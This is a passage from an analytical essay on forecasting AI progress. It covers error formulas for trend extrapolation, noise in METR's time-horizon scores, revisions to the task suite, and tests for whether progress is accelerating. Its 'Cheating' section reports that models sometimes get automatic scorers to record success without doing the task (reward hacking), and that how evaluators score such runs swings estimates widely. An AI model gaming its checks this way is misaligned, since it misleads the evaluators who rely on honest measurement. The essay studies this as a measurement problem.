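$$\frac{(1+\theta)^2}{1+\theta^2},$$

or about 1.9 if $\theta = 0.63$. With that value, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well from 1 to 20 years ahead, and the full distribution of errors passed the researchers' tests.

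The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the size of the errors. When they estimated autocorrelation directly from the cost series, the average was only about 0.25, and with that value the predicted distribution failed the tests. The higher value may therefore also compensate for something else, such as drifts that change over time. The data did contain trend breaks, which the researchers did not model separately. Still, a single parameter matched the errors at 20 different distances, which was not guaranteed.

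Autocorrelation matters much more for the range of a forecast than for its central estimate. Adjusting the central estimates for it reduced the errors by only a few per cent. In the worked example, $\theta = 0.63$ leaves the one-year range almost unchanged but widens the five-year range from a factor of 24 to about 61. If the forecaster also has to estimate $K$ from seven steps, that factor becomes very roughly 170, though the formula is a poor approximation for such a short record.

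The forecast errors fell steadily as the researchers lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, and by about as much as expected in theory. This suggests that the old data was still relevant. At long range, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, but up to 11 years ahead this bias was small enough to be due to chance.

### How the technologies were selected

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database that selected technologies mainly by whether data existed. They then dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined cane sugar.

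The researchers judged improvement on the whole series, including the years they were about to forecast. A forecaster midway through a series could not have known whether the improvement would last. A technology whose cost fell for a decade and then climbed back might be dropped from the sample, along with some of the largest errors. The researchers did show that removing a random half of the 53 technologies hardly changes the results, but this test can't show the effect of excluding the other 13 beforehand.

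The sample is also narrow. Chemicals and metals account for 39 of the 53 technologies, and much of the chemical data comes from a single book published in 1972. The hindcasts are good evidence that errors grow roughly according to the formula for technologies that keep improving, but weaker evidence of how often improvement stops.

In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were also noisier, so AI trends may be noisier too. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relation. For a technology that improves by 2 doublings a year, faster than any in their data, one curve gives a $K$ of about 0.9 doublings and the other about 1.5. The relation may not carry over to AI capability, which is not a unit cost, but the 0.8 in the worked example is not obviously pessimistic.

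### What the formula gave for solar power

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to the price of solar modules, which had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980 and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. They used all 33 yearly changes, a $K$ of 0.15 in natural logarithms and the autocorrelation of 0.63.

Their central forecast continued the 10% decline, and they put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The same inputs imply a median price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13. Even though solar modules had a long record and about a quarter of the yearly noise in the worked example, the 17-year forecast's 95% range extended nearly a factor of 8 either side of the median.

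Using a cause of progress instead of the calendar narrows such a range only if the cause has fluctuated a great deal in the past, because fluctuations make its effect easier to measure. Lafond and colleagues worked out the errors for forecasts based on cumulative production (Wright's law) and tested the result on 51 products and technologies. If production grows at a constant rate, the error formula is identical to the one for the random walk, even when the forecaster knows future production exactly.

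### From a range of values to a range of dates

People usually want to know when AI will reach some level. To convert an error in level into an error in time, we divide it by the drift. In the worked example, the five-year projection has a standard error of 2.3 doublings, or a little over a year of progress.

That shortcut ignores an asymmetry in the dates. Suppose we want to forecast when the horizon will rise from 5 hours to 5,120, which takes ten doublings. The central estimate is five years. The top of the 95% range reaches 5,120 hours after 3.3 years, but the bottom takes 8.4, because slow progress also leaves more time for errors to build up. With an autocorrelation of 0.63, the range widens to between 3.0 and 10.2 years.

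A forecast is often clearer when it gives a probability for each date, as Farmer and Lafond's did for solar modules undercutting a hypothetical competitor. In the example with independent shocks, the horizon has a 16% chance of being above 5,120 hours after four years, a 50% chance after five and a 77% chance after six.

A government or a company can plan around "probably between three and eight years", even though a factor of 24 either way sounds useless. The dates are this informative only because the drift is large compared with the noise. With a drift of 1 doubling a year and everything else unchanged, the central date would be ten years away and the range would run from 5 to 29 years.

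### The projection to October 2028

The 17-week projection by Ho and colleagues, with its 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, was for October 2028. To see what the interval covers, we can retrace the calculation. The paper converts a model's capability score $C$ into a time horizon in minutes with

$$\text{horizon} = e^{3.69C - 4.58}.$$

GPT-5 has a score of 2.65, which corresponds to a horizon of about 3 hours. If the score rises for three years at 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the interval for the slope, it reaches 4.00, a horizon of 2.6 weeks. At 0.67 units a year, the top of the interval, it reaches 4.66, a horizon of 30 weeks. These horizons match the ends of the published interval, so that interval appears to reflect only the uncertainty in the slope.

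The central slope of 0.55 gives about 8 weeks by the same calculation. The published 17 weeks corresponds to a score of about 4.5, which is the three-year projection in the paper's appendix. These conversions also require counting a week as 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, the published projection is about 71 weeks, with an interval of 11 to 126.

The interval doesn't account for the shocks that will occur before October 2028, or for error in GPT-5's score or in the conversion to time horizons. The fit behind that conversion leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, and the projection applies the conversion far beyond the horizons of existing models.

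The published interval also doesn't account for the choice of data. The slope of 0.55 comes from models released since 2023. When Ho and colleagues included older models, they got 0.42 units a year and a projected score of about 3.8, which the same formula converts to a little over one week. When they let the slope change once, they got 0.69 units a year since April 2024, which would give about 37 weeks. Both results fall outside the interval.

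The random walk gives a rough estimate of how much error future noise alone would add. The record since 2023 is about as long as the three-year forecast, so the two terms in the error formula are about equal, and including future noise multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{2}$. The interval around a centre of 8 weeks would then run from about 1.4 to 44 weeks. Even this is probably too narrow, because it is based on the published uncertainty in the slope, which an ordinary straight-line fit understates when shocks accumulate.

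## Measurement noise in AI capability scores

The random walk with drift starts its forecast from the latest score and treats it as exact, but in AI the latest score is usually the least exact in the series. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which is 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months and more than two years if they double every seven.

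### Why the error grows near the top of the task suite

Only tasks whose outcome is uncertain help to estimate a model's horizon. If a model almost always succeeds at one-minute tasks, another success adds almost no information, and neither does another failure at a task far beyond its ability. In METR's logistic model, a task counts in proportion to $w = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of success. This weight is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%.

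Write $x_i$ for the base-2 logarithm of task $i$'s length, and $\bar x$ for the average of these, weighted by $w_i$. The standard error of the horizon, in doublings, is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sum w_i} + \frac{(\log_2 h - \bar x)^2}{\sum w_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}}.$$

This formula closely resembles the one for the error of a trendline. The first term shrinks as the suite gains informative tasks. The second term grows as the horizon $h$ moves away from the centre of those tasks, because the steepness of the curve, $\beta$, is an estimate.

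An imaginary suite has 20 tasks at each of 11 lengths, which double from 1 minute to about 17 hours. $\beta$ is 0.6 per doubling, which makes the 80% horizon about one-fifth of the 50% horizon, as in Kwa and colleagues' results. Each model tries each task once.

| True 50% horizon | Expected failures in 220 tasks | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | 110 | factor of 1.5 |
| 17 hours | 28 | factor of 2.1 |
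| 68 hours | 11 | factor of 5.2 |

The strongest model fails so rarely that a handful of results determine its score. Its horizon also lies beyond the longest task, so the score is itself an extrapolation of the fitted curve past the data.

METR's real intervals are wider than these, even for models in the middle of the suite. GPT-4's interval is about a factor of 2 either way in the January table that introduced Time Horizon 1.1, the current version of the test. One reason is that the 228 tasks belong to only 79 families of related tasks, so they amount to fewer than 228 independent trials. Repeated runs don't help much, because running a model six times on one task gives far less information than running it once on each of six unrelated tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if a model's runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs on a single task should be all successes or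 all failures. The real share was 83%.

To capture this, METR uses a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and runs at random from its own results and refitting the curve. The intervals are lopsided for the strongest models. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, and its interval extends down by a factor of 2.4 and up by a factor of 5.5. The model's successes on long tasks rule out a very low horizon, but the suite has few tasks hard enough to rule out a very high one.

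Adding long tasks to the test helps reduce measurement noise. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an upper limit above 20 hours, and attributed that high limit to noise from limited test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In January METR increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. This improvement did not hold for Opus 4.6, the newest model, which came out a month later.

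### Scores that are only a lower bound

By May 2026 METR's estimate for the leading model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours". METR also added a notice to its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Entering such a value as 16 hours when fitting a line pulls the slope down if the true horizon is higher, and leaving it out discards the evidence that the model is strong. The standard solution is to treat the value as censored, which means scoring each candidate line by the probability it gives to a horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of one doubling. A line that predicts 12 hours for Mythos gives that outcome a 34% chance, and a line that predicts 32 hours gives it 84%. The result therefore favours the second line by about 2.5 to 1, but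 it barely distinguishes a prediction of 100 hours from one of 1,000.

METR's time-horizon chart omits some models. In May METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a published horizon, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record. It cites limited capacity, but it also publishes only estimates it is confident in. If the strongest models are the hardest to estimate, the chart will tend to have gaps where progress has been fastest.

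The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the suite lacks long enough tasks only at the 50% level, and still has plenty at 80%. The imaginary suite supports his objection, since the 80% horizon is the better measurement for a model near the top of the suite's range. The model with a 68-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of about 14 hours, which lies within the range of the tasks. The 95% range for that 80% horizon spans a factor of 2.4, compared with 5.2 for the 50% horizon.

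The 80% horizon has its own weakness because it depends on how steep the fitted curve is. The Decoder reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, about the same as for older models. Its 50% horizon was nearly 11 times longer, while the usual ratio is four to six. METR's original method estimates a separate steepness for each model, and those estimates are noisy. When a METR researcher gave all the models a common steepness, the curves predicted held-out results better, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same. Much of the apparent difference in steepness between models is therefore probably noise. Opus 4.5 may still have been unusually good at long tasks and unreliable at short ones, but a forecaster shouldn't infer much from an unusual gap between a new model's 50% and 80% horizons.

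Time horizons become even harder to measure as the required success rate rises. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could then determine the result.

### Cheating

Models sometimes get the automatic scorer to record a success without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for runs where this happened using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them.

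How evaluators score cheating can outweigh every other source of error. METR's June 2026 estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. More failures mean a shorter horizon, so the lowest estimate must come from counting cheating as failure and the highest from counting it as success.

The imaginary suite shows how the range can get so wide. A model with a 68-hour horizon should fail 11 tasks, and one with a 17-hour horizon should fail 28. So if reviewers change 17 of the 220 results from success to failure, roughly where a weaker model would fail, the horizon drops by a factor of 4. For a model in the middle of the suite, the same number of changes would cut the horizon by slightly less than half.

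It isn't obvious how to score a run in which the model cheated. Counting it as a failure understates the model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping the run assumes the model would have done as well on that task as on others of the same length, but models may well cheat most where they are stuck. A bootstrap doesn't cover this uncertainty, because it resamples results that have already been scored. Adding more runs wouldn't remove the problem either, though better tasks would.

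### How changing the test changes past scores

When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or allowed reward hacking. METR then retested 14 models. These are some of the results, in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change | 95% interval, old suite | 95% interval, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
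| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 2.5 to 10.3 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0 to 16.1 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 28 to 94 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 48 to 165 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 68 to 281 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 110 to 1,268 | 170 to 729 |

METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals, so those intervals were adequate. Small differences between models were less stable. The later version of GPT-4 had a horizon more than 50% longer than the earlier version's on the old suite, but the two are level on the new one.

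Part of the change came from new software for running the tests. METR tested five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon went from 122 minutes to 164, Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270, and GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0. On the new tasks, the three models METR compared had almost the same horizons with either software. METR concluded that the tasks and chance variation between runs explained most of the revisions.

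The pattern of the revisions matters more for forecasting than their size. The estimates for both versions of GPT-4 fell, while those for all the later models in the table rose. Between GPT-4 0314 and Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by 5.7 doublings on the old suite and 6.5 on the new one. As a result, METR's doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them, and that the two suites therefore measure slightly different things. If so, each doubling time is specific to its suite, and adding more tasks of either kind wouldn't bring the two figures together.

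Scores can also change when the tasks stay the same. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The January figures, including the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, predate the correction.

It makes sense that newer models moved more, because flattening a curve raises the estimate more when the model's horizon lies further above the centre of the informative tasks. If a penalty reduces the curve's steepness from 0.6 to 0.5, a horizon at the centre hardly changes, but one two doublings above it moves to 2.4 doublings above, which raises the estimate by about a third. METR warns that its results are becoming more sensitive to such analysis choices as models approach the top of the suite. At the doubling times above,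 a 20% cut equals six to ten weeks of progress, so this mistake had little effect on long-range forecasts.

### Errors in the human times

Time horizons also depend on how long each task takes humans, and METR's standard intervals treat those times as exact even though they are rough. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically has about four human attempts, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate. The data is weakest for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and tasks of this length determine the best models' scores.

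In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including this uncertainty in task times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. The increase is small because random errors in the times of many tasks largely average out.

Errors that all run in the same direction don't average out. If METR's contractors were all faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals usually differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only the successful attempts, so a task that most people fail can look short. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in 2 and 4 hours, and the others give up after 6. The geometric mean of the successes is 2.8 hours, but the median time for all four would be at least 5 hours. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28%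 to 47%.

None of these variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The analysis has had little outside scrutiny so far, and the author says that AI wrote practically all of the code. But the code is public, and the main result is what one would expect from the arithmetic of fitting a line.

### Which errors cancel in the slope

The least-squares slope through scores $y_i$ at dates $d_i$ is

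$$\frac{\sum (d_i - \bar d)\, y_i}{\sum (d_i - \bar d)^2}.$$

If every horizon is too long by the same factor, every $y_i$ on the logarithmic scale is too high by the same constant $c$. The deviations $d_i - \bar d$ sum to zero, so $c$ cancels and the slope does not change. Horizons that are all wrong by a factor of 2.3 can therefore still give the right doubling time, but a forecast of when AI will reach a fixed level would be off by about 5 to 8 months.

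Comparisons between two models benefit in the same way. If both tried the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises both scores, so two models with overlapping intervals may still differ clearly. METR's intervals reflect how much results might change with an entirely new set of tasks, so they overstate the uncertainty about which of two models did better on this set.

An error in the recorded task times that grows with task length would bias the measured doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. Suppose the times are right at one minute but only half what they should be at 8 hours, with the error growing steadily in between. Progress from one minute to 8 hours is 8.9 doublings, but the chart would show 7.9, so a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be 116 days.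 METR says its contractors for software tasks had more experience than those for machine learning and cybersecurity, so the skill of the comparison group varies across the suite. Checking whether it varies with task length would require METR's unpublished data, which ErnestScribbler has asked to see.

Errors that affect mainly the newest models don't cancel either. Too few hard tasks, disputed cheating and the regularisation mistake all cause errors of this kind. They distort the slope more than errors in the middle of the series would, because the slope formula gives the first and last models the most weight. Suppose ten models are spaced evenly over three years, with a true slope of 2.8 doublings a year, which is a doubling time of about 131 days. If the last score is one doubling too high, the fitted slope rises by 0.16 doublings a year, or 6%. The estimate from the first and last scores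 alone, which is the appropriate one for a random walk, rises by 12%. If the last model's horizon is 270 hours rather than 11, the fitted slope is about 0.75 doublings a year higher, more than a quarter of the true rate, and the forecast starts 4.6 doublings higher.

The scores are precise enough to estimate the slope if the trendline covers several years and does not depend heavily on the latest model. That model's score alone is too imprecise a starting point for a forecast. When measurement noise dominates, the fitted line's value at the latest date is a safer starting point, though using it discards part of any real jump.

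### Whether difficulty rises steadily with length

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026. Their first model replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible function $f$:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI system $j$. All the systems share the function $f$, which is a monotone spline, a smooth curve that can bend or flatten but never turn downwards. METR had already tried fitting a separate spline to each system, but these did not beat a simple logistic curve.

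The second model comes from item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. It gives every task its own difficulty, made up of the part that human time predicts, a part that its family shares and a part of its own:

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i.$$

It also allows for the fact that repeated runs of a system on the same task tend to agree.

The researchers compared the models by splitting the 79 task families into five groups, fitting each model to four groups and predicting the results on the fifth, and repeating this until every group had been predicted. Keeping families whole prevents a model from scoring well just because the data used to fit it included a near-copy of the task. The researchers scored the predictions in 12 ways, and on average both new models beat METR's common-steepness version on all 12.

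Most of the improvement comes from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely depends on task length, so a slight difference in ability moves the horizon a long way. GPT-4's revision in January from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may therefore reflect only a small change in measured ability. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% where the curve is steeper, and a given change in horizon there reflects a larger difference in ability.

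The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so a better curve does little to reduce uncertainty about the current frontier. That uncertainty comes mostly from a shortage of hard tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ directly, without converting them into human time. After they rescaled the abilities to fit METR's horizons as closely as possible, the two series were almost identical, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. This supports the trendline, because its straightness does not depend on human time being a perfect measure of difficulty. But the vertical axis may track a general ability at these tasks better than it tracks hours of human work, and a forecast of "one working month" depends on the axis measuring those hours.

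The conversion gets riskier the further the trendline is extended, because the existing tasks end at about 30 hours and nobody knows the shape of $f$ beyond that. If difficulty levels off again somewhere between a day and a month, horizons could rise sharply without much change in ability. If difficulty starts to rise faster with task length, horizons could stall while ability keeps growing at the old rate.

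### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published its response to the shortage of hard tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate public models on skills relevant to speeding up AI research, and in the rest of the title they describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". They use a new index, MCI, alongside time horizons. Separate parts of the analysis cover robustness checks, diagnostics for the horizons, and how they estimated difficulty and human performance.

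Newsroom America reports that the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one open-ended task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

Longer tasks, which strong models are more likely to fail, should lower the upper limits of those models' intervals. But few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test, so METR will probably have to rely on estimated human times even more than it did in January. If the estimates are off by the same factor at every length, the slope won't change. If METR overestimates month-long tasks by a factor of 4 but gets the short ones right, the chart will show two doublings that never happened, equivalent to 8 to 14 months of progress at the doubling times above.

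Grading open-ended tasks also involves human judgement. METR's staff, for example, scored the evaluations that models designed. When people do the grading, disagreement among them adds to the error in a score.

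## Telling a change of slope from noise

A trendline that covers several years gives a fairly precise average slope, but that average is too low for a forecast if progress sped up halfway through. Fitting only the recent models avoids this problem, but a few noisy scores then determine the slope. The two kinds of estimate are far apart in METR's January table.

### How the window sets the doubling time

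METR fitted a trend to its time horizons from each of three starting years. The last column below extends each rate from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, to a working month of 167 hours.

| Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
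| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The choice of starting year alone moves the date by 17 months.

A short window is noisier than its length suggests. If developers release $r$ models a year and the scores scatter independently around the line with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of a slope fitted over $T$ years is about

$$s\sqrt{\frac{12}{rT^3}}.$$

Halving the window therefore multiplies the error by 2.8, because it leaves half as many models, spread over half the time. If shocks accumulate, as in a random walk, the error is $K/\sqrt{T}$ and halving the window multiplies it by 1.4. Shortening the window from seven years to two multiplies the error by 6.5 in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

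Neither formula accounts for a forecaster who tries several windows and reports the most striking one. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to think that METR did not choose its 2024 window this way. METR's original paper had already suggested, based on only six models, that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. The newest model in that paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so later models provide a test. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by 2.4 doublings in nine months, while the old seven-month doubling time predicts 1.3. The measurement errors in the two scores have a combined standard deviation of about 0.7 doublings, so the later data favours the faster rate, but not conclusively.

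### What two scores can show

OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 121 minutes. Opus 4.5 came out 222 days later with 320 minutes, so the implied doubling time is

$$\frac{222}{\log_2(320/121)} \approx 158 \text{ days}.$$

METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With the same formula, the lower end gives a doubling time of 453 days, which would mean that progress had slowed to less than half its long-run rate. The upper end gives 86 days, which would mean that progress was faster than in any of METR's three windows.

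o3's score is also uncertain, with an interval of 74 to 201 minutes. If the two errors were independent, the 95% range for the doubling time would run from 83 days to nearly five years. The real range is narrower because both models were tested on the same tasks. Still, with errors this large, two scores have to be about a year apart before the difference between a 131-day and an 89-day doubling time exceeds the measurement error.

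Choosing a different first model also changes the result, even with Opus 4.5 as the last one each time:

| First model | Released | Horizon | Doubling time to Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 151 days |
| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 116 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 113 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 158 days |

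Someone who starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet sees rapid progress through 2025, and someone who starts two months later sees a slowdown.

Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate, from February 2026, was too uncertain to distinguish between the three rates. Extending them from Opus 4.5 to the release date of Opus 4.6 predicts 6.9, 7.8 and 9.4 hours, all within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee nevertheless thinks the estimate did much to create the impression that AI progress was speeding up.

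### How to test for a break

A test for a break compares a straight line with a line that bends. The bent line always fits the past at least as well, because it has more parameters to adjust, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify them. One common rule is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k\ln n,$$

where $n$ is the number of scores, RSS the sum of squared errors and $k$ the number of parameters. The curve with the lower BIC wins. A single bend adds two parameters, the new slope and the date of the break. With 16 models, the bent line has to cut the squared error by at least 29% to win, and with 40 models by at least 17%.

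This penalty is too lenient when the analyst has searched for the date. If a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time on a date fixed in advance, an analyst who tries ten independent dates will get at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Candidate dates on a real chart share most of their data, so the true figure is lower than 40% but well above 5%. An outside reason for the date helps only if the analyst had it before looking at the scores, because AI news is so frequent that almost any date is close to an important release.

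Accumulating shocks cause more false alarms. In the random walk from the earlier example, with a drift of 2 doublings a year and $K = 0.8$, the average rates in two adjacent two-year windows differ by more than 0.8 doublings a year almost a third of the time. The measured doubling time could go from 7.5 months to 5 without any change in the drift. A test that treats scatter around the line as independent would often detect a break here.

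In METR's series, the strength of the evidence for a change of slope depends on the size of the shocks. The horizon grew by 1.3 doublings a year between GPT-2 (3 seconds, early 2019) and GPT-4 1106 (3.6 minutes, November 2023), and by 3.2 doublings a year between GPT-4 1106 and Opus 4.5. With $K = 0.8$, the difference between the two rates due to random shocks would have a standard deviation of 0.67, so the observed difference is 2.8 standard deviations. With $K = 1.5$, the higher of the two values that Farmer and Lafond's data suggests for such a fast technology, the observed difference is 1.5 standard deviations, which is weak evidence for a break.

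The middle score matters most, because an error in it changes the two rates in opposite directions. It also lies on the flat stretch of METR's difficulty scale, where a small difference in ability changes the horizon a lot. METR's old suite put GPT-4 1106 at 8.5 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. If GPT-2 stays at 3 seconds, those scores give 1.6 doublings a year before GPT-4 1106 and 2.5 after it, so replacing the old suite with the new one doubled the apparent acceleration.

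A better check is how well each curve predicts scores it was not fitted to. The analyst fits each candidate to the data up to some date, measures its errors on later models, then moves the date forward and repeats. A curve that bends to follow noise will predict badly, so the method needs no explicit penalty for extra parameters. However, it requires enough later models to test against, and it doesn't correct for an analyst who thought of the winning curve after seeing all the data.

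### Epoch AI's test of four metrics

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* applied this method to four metrics. The first was the ECI, extended back to March 2022 by adding a score for GPT-3.5. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that combined results on individual questions from several tests, including FrontierMath, whose hardest problems are research-level. The fourth used WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For the last two, Epoch estimated each model's ability with the same kind of logistic model as the ECI's.

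They fitted eight curves to each metric, with $y$ for the score and $t$ for years since the first observation:

| Curve | Formula or rule | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or one with a single break if BIC favours it | Changes at most once |
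| Log-augmented | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

The time horizon was already on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means a constant doubling time and an exponential curve means doubling times keep shrinking.

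The first training sets ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Each then grew one observation at a time. The researchers measured errors on the next score and over 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They had chosen the six-month error in advance as the main comparison. They also removed single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, to see whether the ranking changed. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

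The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line fitted to data from 2023 onward. The reasoning split predicted best across the three. Under this split, reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But on any one metric, several accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

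A single straight line was the best model for WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

The choice of models is unlikely to explain the result. The usual charts include only record-setting models, and a record partly reflects luck. If equally able models have measurement noise of half a doubling, the best of two will score about 0.3 doublings too high on average, and the best of eight about 0.7. A growing number of releases could therefore look like faster progress. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records, and reached the same broad conclusions.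 It also used daily values to keep periods with many releases from counting too heavily.

The reasoning split benefits from hindsight. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so nobody in January 2024 could have drawn a separate line for such models. The later data suggested the split, and the study then tested it on much of the same data. Epoch AI adds that the division isn't clean, because within the same few months developers also began using more computing power to run their models and more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The study is therefore good evidence that something changed around then, but weaker evidence about what changed.

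The three accelerating metrics are also fewer than three independent tests. The ECI and the mathematics index share benchmarks such as FrontierMath, and all three metrics rely heavily on programming and mathematics, fields in which software can check answers and developers can easily train models.

A shared bias could bend several indices at once. Epoch AI needs models scored on both new and older benchmarks to place a new benchmark on the ECI's scale. Suppose developers had trained those models only for the older kind of test. The new benchmark would then look harder than it is, perhaps by 3 points. The next models, trained for the new kind of test, would gain 3 points on the index on top of any general improvement. If the same training helps with METR's software tasks, the time horizon would rise too, and the two charts would appear to confirm each other. These models would be better at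 the tested tasks, but the gain may not extend to other work, and the extra growth would stop once developers had finished adapting.

Even if the acceleration is real and general, the winning curves give different forecasts. Suppose a score gained 5 points, then 10, then 15 in successive years. Over the next three years, it would gain 45 points if the rate stayed at 15 a year, but 75 if the rate kept rising by 5 each year. Epoch AI's main comparison covered six months, which is too short for such curves to move far apart.

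### Why acceleration depends on the scale

Whether AI progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. A time horizon that doubles every four months is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but its gain in hours each year is eight times the previous year's.

More generally, let $y$ be a score that rises steadily and $z = g(y)$ the same score on a different scale. The second derivative of $z$ with respect to time is

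$$z'' = g'(y)\,y'' + g''(y)\,(y')^2.$$

When progress is steady, $y''$ is zero, but the second term remains unless $g$ is a straight line. Steady progress therefore looks like acceleration on a scale stretched at the top and like a slowdown on one compressed at the top.

The ECI has the same problem. In its logistic formula, equal differences in capability correspond to equal changes in the log-odds of success on a given benchmark. But someone could relabel the capabilities on a stretched scale, adjust the benchmark curves to match, and predict exactly the same results, so we can't tell from the benchmark data which scale has the more natural units.

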